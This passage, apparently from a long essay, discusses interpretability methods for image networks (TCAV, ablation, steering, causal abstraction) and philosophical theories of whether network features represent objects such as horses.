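TCAV = (number of zebra photographs with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra photographs)

If S is positive for 80 out of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8.

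In the toy case, the gradient of the horse score is (2, 0) and the ideal vector for grass is (0, 1). Their dot product is zero, which correctly indicates that the score does not depend on grass. But if many of the user's grass photographs also contain horses, the classifier might learn (0.1, 0.99) instead. S is then 0.2 for every photograph. This influence is small and comes entirely from a₁, but TCAV is 1, its maximum, because it counts only the sign of S. Kim and colleagues note that one could use the size of S instead, which would reduce this problem without removing it.

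They also warn that even a random set of photographs yields a vector, because with 30 examples and thousands of activations, a linear classifier can separate almost any two sets. They therefore train the vector many times, typically 500, with different random photographs each time, and test whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. A meaningless vector should give inconsistent scores and fail. The test would not detect a bias caused by horses in the grass photographs, because they would tilt all 500 vectors the same way.

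Kim and colleagues applied the method to GoogLeNet and a later version of Inception, and confirmed that red matters for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. They also used the vectors to sort photographs. When they sorted photographs of stripes by a vector for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest, perhaps because executives wear suits. Sorting photographs this way can show what a vector has picked up from its examples.

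*Explaining Explainability* (2024) identifies further weaknesses. A concept's vectors in different layers may have different effects, and a vector may be entangled with other concepts or depend on where the concept appears in the image. Position dependence is expected in a convolutional network because the method gives each position in a channel's map its own weight. A vector learned from stripes in the middle of an image may therefore respond poorly to stripes at the edge.

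### Encoding and decoding directions

A perfectly accurate probe can still give the wrong direction for an intervention. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) distinguish the encoding direction, along which a network writes a property into its activations, from the decoding direction, which is used to read the property out. They start from a simple model of an activation, a = αs + βd, where α measures how strongly the property is present, s is its encoding direction, and βd is unrelated variation.

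Suppose α measures the presence of a horse, with s = (1, 0), and β measures brightness, with d = (1, 1). The activation vector is then (α + β, β). To recover α, a probe has to subtract the second unit from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). The second unit gets a negative weight although it carries no information about horses, because the probe needs it to cancel the brightness. To recover the encoding direction, one can measure how each unit varies with the probe's reading z = w·a:

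s = cov(a, z) / var(z)

If horses and brightness are independent, this gives (1, 0).

A score for "snow" that equals the second unit's activation depends only on brightness. Moving the activations along (1, 0) doesn't change this score, but moving them along (1, −1) lowers it. A concept activation vector is a probe's weight vector, here (1, −1), so TCAV would give zero for every set of snow photographs. This consistent result would pass the significance test but wrongly suggest that horses lower the snow score. Doumanoglou and colleagues therefore follow earlier advice to test influence along encoding directions.

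Doumanoglou and colleagues find pairs of directions without labelled examples. Their method groups activation vectors by direction, estimates an encoding direction for each group's detector, and favours detectors that are uncertain in the same cases as the network's predictions. It recovered the correct pairs in synthetic data. In real networks, its directions often scored substantially better on measures of interpretability than those from two standard ways of decomposing activations. With both directions, they can also map a property's contribution to a class. They use the decoding direction to measure how much of the property is in each patch, then multiply that amount by how much the class score depends on the encoding direction. In the first toy case, a grass detector would highlight all the grass in the photograph, but the map of the grass's contribution to "horse" would be blank.

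### Removing units

Ablation tests more directly whether a network uses information. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, a follow-up to Network Dissection, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They forced each of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer to output zero, one at a time and without retraining the network, and measured how well the network could still tell each kind of scene from all the others. The four units whose removal most impaired recognition of ski resorts were detectors of snow, mountains, houses and trees.

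They then removed larger groups of units. They ranked the units on the training photographs and measured the damage on different photographs, to avoid choosing units that mattered only by chance.

| Units removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all scenes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for "ski resort" | 64.0% | Not given |
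| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The result for ski resorts was typical of the 365 scenes. On average, removing a scene's 20 most important units reduced accuracy for that scene to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 percentage points. Units that were important for many scenes tended to match a labelled concept more closely.

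These figures weaken Freiesleben's conjecture that removing all 37 of a network's airplane units would do little harm, because they show that a network can depend on a few units for a category. But Bau and colleagues chose the 20 units by the damage they caused, not by their labels, so they didn't test the conjecture itself. The damage also shows only that the network uses the snow unit when recognising ski resorts. Removing the unit would do the same damage if it responded to any bright, smooth surface rather than snow in particular.

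Other ablation studies seem to contradict this. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) compared the selectivity of units in AlexNet and VGG-19 with the effect of deleting them one by one. It reported that deleting object-selective units in one fully connected layer improved classification. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) suggests a partial explanation. Removing one unit usually has little effect on overall accuracy but a significant effect on some categories, so average accuracy can hide what a unit does. The layers also differ, since a fully connected layer comes after the convolutional ones and may contain units that are hardly needed to compute the final scores.

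A network may use a unit even if removing that unit has no effect. Suppose the horse score is max(a₁, a₃), where a₁ and a₃ are the activations of two units that respond equally to horses. Removing either unit leaves the score unchanged, but removing both reduces it to zero. A researcher who removes one unit at a time would conclude that the network uses neither.

### What makes a sparse feature fire

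Ablation tests a feature's effects on later layers. The feature's causes in the image can be just as easy to misidentify, especially in vision transformers, where self-attention moves information between patches. A feature can therefore fire at one patch because of something in another.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, studied sparse features in CLIP's image encoder. They traced a feature's activation at one patch back through the network to score how much each patch of the image contributed to it. One feature, which they named "Despair", fired most strongly on a patch of floor in the background. The patches responsible showed spilled pills, and the feature fired only when a frowning face was also present. Another feature seemed to respond to open mouths but also required eyes and a nose.

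To check these scores, they started with a blank image and added patches of the original, highest-scoring first. The feature's activation returned much faster than when they started with the patches where the feature fired most strongly. This held across the layers they tested, and ordering by score had a small advantage even for features that fire in the expected place. A mostly blank image is unlike any photograph, so the test may exaggerate or understate the difference for normal images.

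Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand. Features that fire in a different place from their causes were rare before layer 9, and the few they found there fired only at the classification token. The proportion peaked at about 14% in layer 22, where examples included features for "knight in armour" and "three". The researchers acknowledge that their judgements were subjective. Still, the usual practice of naming a feature after the patches where it fires seems reasonably safe in early layers and less so in late ones. None of these tests shows whether the network uses a feature, since a feature with well-understood causes could still have no effect on the output.

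### Setting a feature to a chosen value

Steering means setting a feature to a chosen value and observing the effect. The effect is easiest to see in a network that produces images. Bau and colleagues studied a network that generates pictures of churches. When they removed the 20 units that best matched trees, the area of trees in 10,000 generated pictures fell by 53.3%, and the walls and windows behind the trees appeared. When they forced 20 door units to high values at a chosen position, the network drew a door there, in a size and style that suited the building. It readily added doors to walls, especially where there was already a window, but hardly ever to trees or the sky. Whether these units produce a door therefore depends on the context, which their correlation with doors would not have shown.

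The choice of value matters. Let the horse score from the first toy case have an additional term:

s = 2a₁ + 5 · max(0, a₂ − 4)

No photograph makes a₂ greater than 1, so the extra term is always zero and the scores in the table stay the same. But a researcher who sets a₂ to 6 will see the horse score rise by 10, and may conclude that the network uses grass as evidence of horses. The effect is real, but no photograph triggers the mechanism behind it. Ablation can cause a milder version of the same problem. Rectified units are often at zero, but there may be no photograph that leaves a snow unit at zero while every other unit responds to a snowy slope.

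Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, steer sparse features in transformers and turn the result back into a picture. If a feature has activation f and direction d at some patch, they change the patch's activation vector h to

h′ = h + (γ − 1) f d

The feature's activation is multiplied by γ, so γ = 1 leaves it unchanged, γ = 0 removes it and γ = 3 triples it. The method adds only the resulting change to the original vector, so errors in the autoencoder's reconstruction don't affect the result. It edits only the patches that account for most of the feature's activation. A separate network, trained to reconstruct images from patch vectors, then generates an image from the edited vectors. For one feature, the photographs that activated it were consistent with pale tail feathers, the tail's pose or a bird in flight. Increasing the feature made the tail whiter,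 which favours the colour interpretation.

To test whether such pictures help, they showed a language model two similar photographs and asked which one excites a given feature more. Guessing would be right half the time. These are the results for features of DINOv3, a recent vision transformer:

| Evidence given to the language model | Photographs of birds (NABirds) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| A written description of the feature | 62.8% | 74.1% |
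| Images that excite it | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Images that excite it, steered pictures | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Images that excite it, images that don't | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 76.2% |

Steered pictures helped with birds, where photographs differ in small details, but slightly reduced accuracy on ImageNet. Adding steered pictures to the two kinds of photograph improved accuracy in seven of the eight combinations of the study's two networks and four image collections. Images that don't excite the feature helped more and are much easier to obtain.

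Gu and colleagues also checked whether steering changed the target feature in the intended direction. It did so only 64.4% of the time for features of single patches, and 87.0% of the time for features of the classification token, which they steered indirectly through combinations of patch features. A steered picture may therefore show changes that have little to do with its feature. When the researchers moved the patch vectors along the full gradient of a classification-token feature, the picture began to collapse once the change exceeded about 1% of the vectors' overall size, and the target feature's response weakened as well. Changes along combinations of sparse directions could be much larger before this happened. But a separate network generates the picture, so even a clean result shows only that a property is associated with the feature, and doesn't show that a classifier uses it.

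### Causal abstraction

One way to avoid unrealistic values is an interchange intervention, which copies an activation from another image, as in the earlier misrepresentation test with a horse and an empty field. The copied value comes from a real image, but its combination with the field image's other activations may be new.

Causal abstraction uses such interventions to test a simplified causal model M of the network, for example one with a variable for whether there is a horse and another for the network's answer. A map τ translates the network's activations into values of M's variables, and each intervention i on the network N has a counterpart ω(i) on the model. M is a causal abstraction of N if

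τ(Run(Nᵢ)) = Run(M_ω(i))

for every intervention in the chosen set. In words, intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same values as making the corresponding intervention on the model. When we copy the unit's activation from the horse picture, the model's variable changes to "horse" and its answer should change with the network's.

Geiger, Harding and Icard argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that a state that fills a role in such a model meets both conditions, information and use. The state varies with the property, and changing it changes the output as the model predicts. The unit a₂ from the toy case would fail because a model in which grass contributes to the horse score predicts that overwriting a₂ will change the score, but the score stays the same.

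The abstraction can match variables with directions in a layer's activation space instead of with units. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network trained on two pairs of objects to answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. The obvious method is to decide for each pair whether its objects match, and then compare the two answers. No set of units in the network corresponded to these intermediate answers, but after researchers rotated a layer's activation space, they found directions that did.

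Allowing rotations raises the question of how complicated the map may be. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if the map is unrestricted, practically any network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it, given mild assumptions about the network's size and layers. As with an overpowered probe, a complicated enough map can perform the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. Geiger and colleagues accept that such a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but deny that this always explains anything. A good explanation should also predict what the network does with new inputs, which a contrived map is unlikely to help with. They cite work on language models in which simple linear maps did help.

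Predictive accuracy doesn't clearly favour "horse", the content we would expect for the horse unit. A model with the variable "horse or cow at night" already fits the earlier 1,000 images more closely than one with "horse". If the unit responds to new cows at night as often as to the old ones, that model will also predict better on new images. Geiger and colleagues suggest another reason to prefer the simpler "horse" model. If the larger system treats a response as an error and tends to correct it, the simpler model describes the behaviour that these corrections move the network towards. This reason depends on how the network learns as well as on its present causal structure.

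Their account also assumes that the inputs and outputs already have content. In an image classifier, people supply the content of the outputs, but the inputs are pixel values. Causal abstraction can show that a state functions as "horse" in the computation from pixels to label, but it can't show whether the state represents the animal or the pattern the animal produces in the image.

### Räz's critique of concept identification

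Räz (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, doubts that methods like these can identify a network's concepts. He distinguishes a concept's extension, the set of things that fall under it, from its meaning, which includes its relations to other concepts (a cat is an animal and usually has fur). Network Dissection and TCAV both identify concepts through examples, which are only part of an extension, and many meanings fit the same examples. For instance, an image region that contains an airplane also contains a tube with wings. Räz connects this to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's argument that reference is indeterminate, since pointing at something doesn't determine which description of it is meant.

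A related problem comes from Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument. Choosing the best explanation from a list gives the truth only if the truth is on the list, and Network Dissection's list of labels is fixed. TCAV is less vulnerable because users can supply examples of any concept, but it still defines concepts by examples and finds only those that a linear classifier can separate. Feature visualization doesn't depend on a list, but its optimisation may stop at an image that is only a local optimum.

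Räz suggests applying several imperfect methods to the same network and trusting a result more if they agree. Agreement is weaker evidence when the methods share a flaw. For example, Network Dissection and TCAV could both go wrong if all the available horse photographs show grass. He also suggests building artificial image collections with labels for parts and textures as well as categories, then checking whether the methods find these intermediate concepts. Artificial images can also separate properties that always occur together in photographs, as drawn curves did for the curve detectors. A picture of a winged tube that is plainly not an airplane could do the same for an airplane unit.

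Räz also sees some evidence of meaning beyond extension. A network trained only to classify scenes such as "airfield" and "hangar" can develop an airplane unit that helps it classify several of them, which suggests that it has learned a relation between concepts. Ablating the unit strengthens this evidence by showing which scene classifications depend on it. In Bau and colleagues' scene classifier, one such unit could distinguish ImageNet's airplanes from its other objects with 85.6% accuracy, although nobody had trained the network to recognise airplanes.

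He also recommends studying whole sets of concepts, because the boundaries of one may depend on the others. Languages with fewer colour words divide colours differently, so the colours a word covers depend on which other words the language has. Similarly, whether a horse unit should count as covering cows at night may depend on whether the same layer has a unit for cows.

Experiments can't rule out every alternative description of what a feature represents. To adapt Quine's example, any image of a horse is also an image of undetached horse parts, and no intervention on pixels or activations can distinguish the two. The same is true when a person uses the word "horse", so this indeterminacy isn't specific to image networks. Experiments can, however, distinguish "horse" from "horse on grass", because a photograph can show a horse on sand.

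## How training could give a feature the function of representing something

According to theories that base content on function, whether a unit represents "horse" or "horse or cow at night" depends on how the unit came to be in the network. Units in an image network arise through training, so the answer depends largely on whether training can confer functions as natural selection does.

### What a gradient step rewards

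Take a network that answers only "horse" or "not horse", with a score that depends on one unit, s = wa + b. Let a be 1 when the unit fires and 0 when it doesn't, and let p = σ(s) be the probability that the network gives to "horse". The label y is 1 for "horse" and 0 otherwise. If the error is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, each training step changes the weight as follows:

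w ← w + η(y − p)a

Suppose w and b start at 0, so that p is 0.5 for every image, and η is 0.2.

| Image | a | Label y | Change in w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1 | 1 | +0.1 |
| Cow at night | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Donkey that an annotator labelled "horse" | 1 | 1 | +0.1 |
| Empty field | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We can repeat the steps on the earlier collection of 1,000 images, in which the unit fires for 100 horses and 40 cows at night, again holding b at zero. The horses raise w and the cows lower it. As w grows, p rises for both, so each horse raises w by less and each cow lowers it by more. The two effects balance when 100(1 − p) = 40p, which gives p = 0.71 and w = 0.92. "Horse or cow at night" still correlates best with the unit's firing, but the horses produced the connection and the cows only weakened it, so this history gives no reason to count cows as part of the unit's function.

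Training also shapes the unit itself. In a real unit, a is not simply 0 or 1. While the unit is active, a = v·x, where x is the input from the layer below and v holds the unit's incoming weights. The rule for these is

v ← v + η(y − p)wx

As long as w is positive, every horse moves v towards its own pattern and every cow moves v away from its pattern. If w is zero, v doesn't change. Training therefore shapes what the unit responds to only if later layers already make some use of the unit. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* objects that teleosemantics takes such organised use for granted, and that objection applies here. In a network, w usually starts at a small random value, and the unit and its use develop together. The equations show how organised use can grow from that small value, but they don't determine how large w must be before the use counts as organised.

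Training differs from natural selection in two ways, but neither seems to prevent it from giving a unit a function. First, natural selection works on a population whose members leave different numbers of offspring, while a gradient step adjusts a single network. But learning within one lifetime can also explain why a trait persists, as Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Second, natural selection can favour only effects that organisms already have. At w = 0 the unit has no effect on the score, yet the first step strengthens its connection because the calculation shows that a larger w would have lowered the error. After that step, the unit does affect the score, and its connection would shrink again if the unit began to raise the error.

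Some networks also go through something closer to selection among variants. In *The physics of representation*, Poldrack (2020) describes research on primate vision in which researchers trained many networks with different architectures and kept the one that recognised objects best, a process he compares to evolution.

### Horses, labels or a lower error

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares training to natural selection and identifies the function of a configuration of weights with its role in minimising the loss, the error that training reduces. This role must be more specific than "lowering the loss", which applies equally to a unit for horses, a unit for grass and every other part that training strengthened. Similarly, although the heart raises fitness, biologists say its function is to pump blood.

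The horse unit lowered the loss by helping the network match the labels. In the table, a donkey labelled "horse" strengthens the connection exactly as a horse does, so the unit's function could be to indicate what annotators call a horse. This differs from indicating horses only if annotators make systematic mistakes. If they mislabel 3 donkeys out of 100, the first pass adds 0.1 to the connection three times and subtracts about 0.1 for each of the other 97 donkeys, so training discourages the unit from firing for donkeys. If they label all donkeys "horse", training encourages the unit to fire for donkeys, and indicating them becomes part of its function.

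ImageNet's labeling also makes it harder to claim that the unit's function is to indicate the animal itself. The annotators judged the photographs by looking at them, as the network must. They label a convincing plastic horse "horse" too, and that photograph also strengthens the connection. Training therefore rewards the unit for indicating that something looks like a horse to a person who sees the same photograph. A teleosemanticist can still say that horses explain the success, because nearly every case also involved a real horse, but the labels do not distinguish a horse from a perfect imitation.

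Poldrack is more confident, arguing that philosophers' worries about indeterminate functions don't arise for networks, since we know exactly what objective the network was trained on. If that objective is to minimise errors in classifying objects, answering "gibbon" for a picture of a panda is an error, and nobody needs to consider whether the output means "gibbon or a certain kind of panda picture". This argument works well for outputs with clear labels, but less well for a unit in the middle of the network, which has no label of its own. The objective favours a unit that responds to furry legs if the unit helps to classify dogs, but doesn't determine whether the unit's function is to indicate legs, fur or dogs.

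### Training on hidden patches

Self-supervised training doesn't use annotators. Suppose a network has to predict the brightness of a hidden patch below a brown shape. If the shape is a horse's flank, the patch contains a dark leg and its brightness is 0.2. If the shape is the back of a sofa, the patch shows a pale wall and its brightness is 0.8. If the two are equally common and the network can't tell them apart, its best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.09 each time. A unit that fires only for horses lets the network predict 0.2 or 0.8 correctly every time. Training will therefore favour such a unit, although nobody has labelled the pictures that contain horses.

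Success now depends on other pixels in the same photograph. A plastic horse has a leg in the right place, so firing for it is as useful as firing for a living one. Firing for a living horse in tall grass may make the prediction worse, because no leg is visible. This history better supports the view that the feature represents something like "visible horse-shaped body" than the view that it represents the animal, much as Neander's theory would predict.

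### Captions and CLIP's multimodal neurons

CLIP learns by matching photographs with their captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes a unit in the resulting image network that responded to photographs of spiders and of a person dressed as Spider-Man, to drawings of the character, and to images of the written word "spider". These images have hardly any visual pattern in common, so the unit can't merely be detecting a shared pattern.

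Caption training explains why such a unit is useful. A picture of a spider and a picture of a sign that reads "spider" both tend to have captions that mention spiders, so responding to both helps CLIP match each picture to its caption. This history supports the view that the unit's function is to indicate the topic of a likely caption. Goh and colleagues also showed CLIP a Granny Smith apple, and it gave the correct label a probability of 86%. When they stuck a paper note reading "iPod" on the apple, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 99.7%. This is a mistake if the goal is to identify the object, but it is less obviously a failure of the units involved, because writing in a photograph is often a good guide to its caption.

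In one respect, captions can tie a unit more closely to the object than labels do, because the person who wrote the caption may have seen the object itself. Someone who photographs a plastic horse in the garden will probably call it a statue, even if the picture would fool a stranger. If the photograph contains any clue that the horse is plastic, such as a seam or a metal base, training on the caption can teach the network to tell such statues from real horses.

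### The challenge from language models

The same problem is more severe for language models because they learn from text. Word2vec, an early and simple case, gives every word a vector, called an embedding, and adjusts the vectors until each one predicts nearby words well. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies a theory like Millikan's and concludes that embeddings describe the contexts in which words appear. On this view, the vector for "horse" is about nearby words such as "saddle" and "gallop", not about horses.

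Mallory classifies embeddings as pushmi-pullyu representations, Millikan's term for states that describe and direct at the same time, as a beaver's tail slap both indicates danger and makes other beavers dive. He also argues that embeddings represent as a map does, because transformations between embeddings correspond to transformations between the things they represent. So he thinks that embeddings have content and that this content is about language.

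*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reaches a similar result for large language models. It argues that their activation vectors and features represent co-occurrence statistics after pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. Fine-tuning on people's judgements then redirects them towards human beliefs as expressed in text and annotations. The obstacle to saying that they represent the world is their history of selection. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), a defender of teleosemantics would have to show that a model has functions directed at particular things in the world and that representing those things helps to fulfil them. The conference paper also maintains that a system can understand without being directed at the world, so its conclusion does not rule out understanding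 in these models.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that language models can meet the requirement. The texts used to train them carry information about the world because people who live in it wrote them. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium also rest on what others have told them. Fine-tuning for accuracy then favours internal states that help a model produce true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. The conference paper's objection can be raised against this last step, because the people who judge the answers can reward only what they believe to be true.

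### Whether the challenge carries over to photographs

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) treats confinement to text as the main obstacle to saying that language models represent the world. Image networks don't have this obstacle, because the pixels in a photograph of a horse are produced by light from the horse. If a second horse had been in the field, the photograph would show it even if the photographer hadn't noticed it, whereas a written description would mention it only if the writer had.

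This difference makes it easier for an image network to carry information about objects, but the conference paper's challenge is about what training selects for, and much the same argument applies to image networks. Training on hidden patches selects for predicting which patches occur together, and training on labels selects for agreement with annotators' beliefs. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar point with an imaginary device, the sensorigraph, that records a person's sensory and motor signals. A model trained on the recordings would have much richer information about the world than one trained on text, but this alone would not make its internal states represent the world. In a later post on the Brains Blog, they apply this to pixels, which a model could process without representing anything beyond patterns in them. To represent more than that, the model also needs the right history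 of learning.

Patches occur together for a different reason than words do. "Saddle" appears near "horse" because writers put it there, while a leg appears below a flank because both belong to one animal. Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively allow that prediction alone may be enough to give a state the function of representing something in some domains. For instance, a model that predicts legal moves in a board game can develop states that track the board, since the board determines which moves are legal. Objects also affect which patches appear together in a photograph, but less strictly, and a network can predict many patches from colour and texture without tracking any object. The argument from co-occurrence is therefore weaker for images than for text, and how much weaker depends on whether training kept the particular unit because it tracked objects.

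The doubt nearly disappears for networks that control robots. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention models trained on combinations of images, language, bodily states and movements. If training favours an internal state because it helps a robot's hand close around a cup, success depends on where the cup is rather than on the label someone gave it.

### The job description

William Ramsey, who counts edge detectors as mere receptors, holds that a state should be called a representation only if it does a representation's job. Poldrack argues that the internal states of object-recognition networks meet this "job description". A greyscale photograph of his cat has 1,542,984 pixels, each with 256 possible values, so there are 256 to the power of 1,542,984 possible pictures of that size. No system could store the right answer for each. He argues that networks can recognise objects with only tens of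 millions of weights because their structure matches that of the world. Neighbouring pixels usually belong together, and objects consist of parts that consist of smaller parts.

Poldrack accepts that responding reliably to something isn't enough to represent it. Certain cells in the pancreas respond reliably to blood sugar, but few philosophers would say that they represent it as thoughts represent things. In a network, however, the layers break an image down in a way that mirrors how objects are composed, and many noisy versions of the same cat photograph end up close together in activation space. Poldrack also requires that a representation can still function when the thing it represents is absent. His evidence for this comes from an animal experiment, in which researchers stimulated particular neurons in a mouse's visual cortex and the mouse behaved as if it were seeing a pattern that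 wasn't there.

The argument from numbers establishes that a network must exploit regularities in images, but not that any particular unit stands for an object, since fur and grass have regularities too. For image networks, the nearest equivalent of the mouse experiment is the misrepresentation test with the horse and the empty field. A unit that passes this test performs part of its function even when no horse is present, which is better evidence of representation than a match between the network's structure and the world's.

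### Duede's doubts about units and layers

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, distinguishes two senses of representation. If a representation is an internal pattern that helps a system reach some goal, networks trivially have them. Duede focuses on whether a network represents its subject as a scientific model does, through a correspondence between the two. He argues that it does so only as a whole and only roughly. People interpret the inputs and outputs as standing for things in the world, but he sees no good reason to believe that the units and layers in between stand for particular aspects of it. He compares networks to highly idealised models such as lattice models of fluids, in which particles hop around a grid. These models reproduce the overall flow, although the grid corresponds to nothing in a real fluid.

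Much of Duede's case consists of objections to arguments for the opposite view. Ordinary convolutional networks have layers that resemble those of the visual cortex, but they lack backward connections, which outnumber forward ones in the cortex by about ten to one. Maps of which pixels mattered for the answer "eagle" don't show how the network used those pixels, even if they highlight the beak, and in other cases the network may have relied on the blurred background typical of wildlife photographs. The fact that layers combine functions doesn't imply that they combine meanings. At most, each layer represents the one before it, as a photograph of a painting of an orchard represents the painting.

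These objections succeed against the arguments they address, but they are weaker against the curve detectors, for which researchers traced the weights, drew artificial curves and rebuilt the mechanism by hand. Duede also considers that every unit might take part in representing everything, in which case no single unit would represent anything specific. The rotation experiment in Network Dissection counts against this for at least some units, because a random rotation would have made no difference if it were true. His caution seems right for most units in late layers, where even the best automatic labels fit poorly.

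### Borrowed meaning

Philosophers contrast derived intentionality, which words get from their users, with original intentionality, which a state has regardless of how anyone interprets it. Wolfgang Stegemann, replying to the post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, holds that all the meaning in an image network is derived, because it comes from the people who produce the training data, choose the objective and interpret the outputs. Another reader, Wojciech Kryszak, points out that engineers also tune the internal states of simple industrial controllers until they guide successful behaviour, and sees no difference in principle between these controllers and image networks.

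Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, applies a version of this view to selection itself. Teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals that evolution selected for feeding and fleeing. A language model's history of selection is connected to the world only through human raters. The same is true of a classifier trained on labels, but hardly of a network trained to predict hidden image patches, because no rater decides what counts as success.

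Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, defend the idea that language models resemble photocopiers, and argue that even a new sentence can inherit its meaning from the human texts behind it. They see a harder problem when a model uses a new name for a new thing, since there is no earlier use from which the name could inherit its reference. Image networks raise a similar problem. Some of their units respond to fine detail beside a smooth area, a concept that neither the annotators nor the designers had in mind. If these units mean something, they can't have borrowed that meaning from anyone. Someone who thinks networks borrow their meaning from people can reply that the units mean nothing until a researcher describes them, or that they share in the purpose for which people built the network. The second reply depends partly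 on how far designers' intentions fix the functions of an artefact's parts, which philosophers dispute.

### A frozen network with an unknown history

Suppose someone finds a network's weights but no record of its training data, objective or output category names. They run the network and see that one unit fires for horses.

According to teleosemantics, the unit may have a definite content that nobody can determine by examining the weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the stronger consequence that two models with identical weights can differ in content. They imagine one language model that went through pre-training and fine-tuning, and another that reached the same weights by a fluke during pre-training alone. The second has only the content that its own history can support. Likewise, two identical image networks could differ in content if one learned from labels and the other from hidden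 patches, even though they would respond identically to every photograph. In practice, the weights may contain clues to their history. For example, a unit that fires for both the animal and the written word "horse" suggests training on captions.

A forum post, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, relaxes the requirement. It ties content to optimisation but does not require the optimisation to trace back to evolution, so a state could qualify if the best explanation of it is that something optimised it. The finder of the file could then argue that the unit's weights are too intricate and well matched to have arisen by chance. This makes it reasonable to say that the unit has some function, but does not establish which one.

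Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers four conditions for representation, none of which involves history. A state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the property, and the state is part of the mechanism behind that behaviour. He doesn't require the behaviour to succeed. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but still has a map. The finder could test all four conditions on the file, but would have to decide whether the network's behaviour is related to horses alone or also to cows at night. Without a history or a task, they would have little basis for deciding.

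Poldrack could still point to the network's structure and the effects of intervening on the unit. But he couldn't use his answer to the disjunction problem here, because it relied on knowing the objective. Duede's modest claim is also harder to defend, because it depends on people interpreting the inputs and outputs, and the outputs' names are missing.

If a network's features get their meaning only from people, that meaning depends on which people count. Suppose someone finds a network without knowing what its designers intended. If the designers' intentions count, its features have a meaning that the finder doesn't know. If present use counts, the finder can give them a new meaning by using the network. One person might use a unit to find photographs of horses, and another might use the same unit to count large animals on a farm after dark. Firing for a cow at night would be a mistake for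 the first use and correct for the second, even though the network's weights are the same.

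## Object or surface cue: texture, local shape, boundaries and background

A feature can track an object by responding to something that usually accompanies it. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a family of InceptionV1 units, fifteen of them in one early layer, that respond to a change from fine detail (high frequency) to smoothness (low frequency). This change often happens at the edge of an object, because a camera focused on the object can blur the background. A photo of a hummingbird, for example, may show every feather on its head and blur the garden behind it. But the units also fire where the brushed metal of a music player meets its shiny screen, and for the text of a watermark.

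The weights show how the units work. Each one draws mainly on two groups of units in earlier layers, one that responds to fine patterns (F) and one that responds to coarse, slowly varying ones (S). For a unit that prefers fine detail on the left, the calculation is roughly

a = max(0, F_left − S_left + S_right − F_right)

Nothing in this formula refers to an object. Tests with drawn patterns confirm this, since each unit responds to the change only within a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen units cover the full circle. In the next layer, however, the signal mostly helps to find objects. Of the 20 units in that layer with the strongest connections to these detectors, eight help detect boundaries. A unit for vertical boundaries responds to a change across a vertical line whichever side has the fine detail, as we would expect if it detected only the boundary.

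### What the detectors represent

Suppose a researcher examines 1,000 image patches. In 100 of them, a finely detailed area meets a smooth one, and 80 of those 100 lie on an object's edge. Another 220 contain an object's edge but no such change in detail. If the unit fires for exactly the 100 changes, its firing carries 0.47 bit of information about changes in detail and only 0.09 bit about edges. An informational theorist would say that the unit represents the change. Fodor's asymmetric dependence theory implies the same, because edges set off the unit only by producing a change in detail, while brushed metal beside a screen sets it off where no object ends.

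Teleosemanticists disagree about whether the unit makes an error when it fires for a watermark. On Neander's theory, the unit has the function of responding to the change, so firing is correct. On Millikan's theory, the signal's meaning depends on the units that use it. If training strengthened their connections because the signal helped them find boundaries, the signal means "boundary here", and firing for a watermark is an error.

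Millikan's answer is less secure here than it is for the frog, because the signal from the high-low detectors has several kinds of consumer. It also contributes to units for bumps, lines, curves and textures, and some of these may benefit from the frequency change itself. Even the boundary units combine the signal with other evidence, such as edges and colour contrast. A watermark can therefore activate the high-low detectors without activating the boundary units, and in that case no error has occurred. It seems more natural to say that the boundary units represent boundaries and that the high-low detectors supply evidence for them.

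A deflationist such as Egan would accept the formula as the full account of what the unit computes. On this view, "boundary cue" is a useful gloss for explaining how the network separates a bird from the garden, and "change in detail" is a better one for explaining why the unit responds to a watermark.

Some photographs contain the change without the edge, so all three can agree on what makes the unit fire. When a cue and an object always occur together, a researcher has to separate them deliberately.

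### A horse and a source tag

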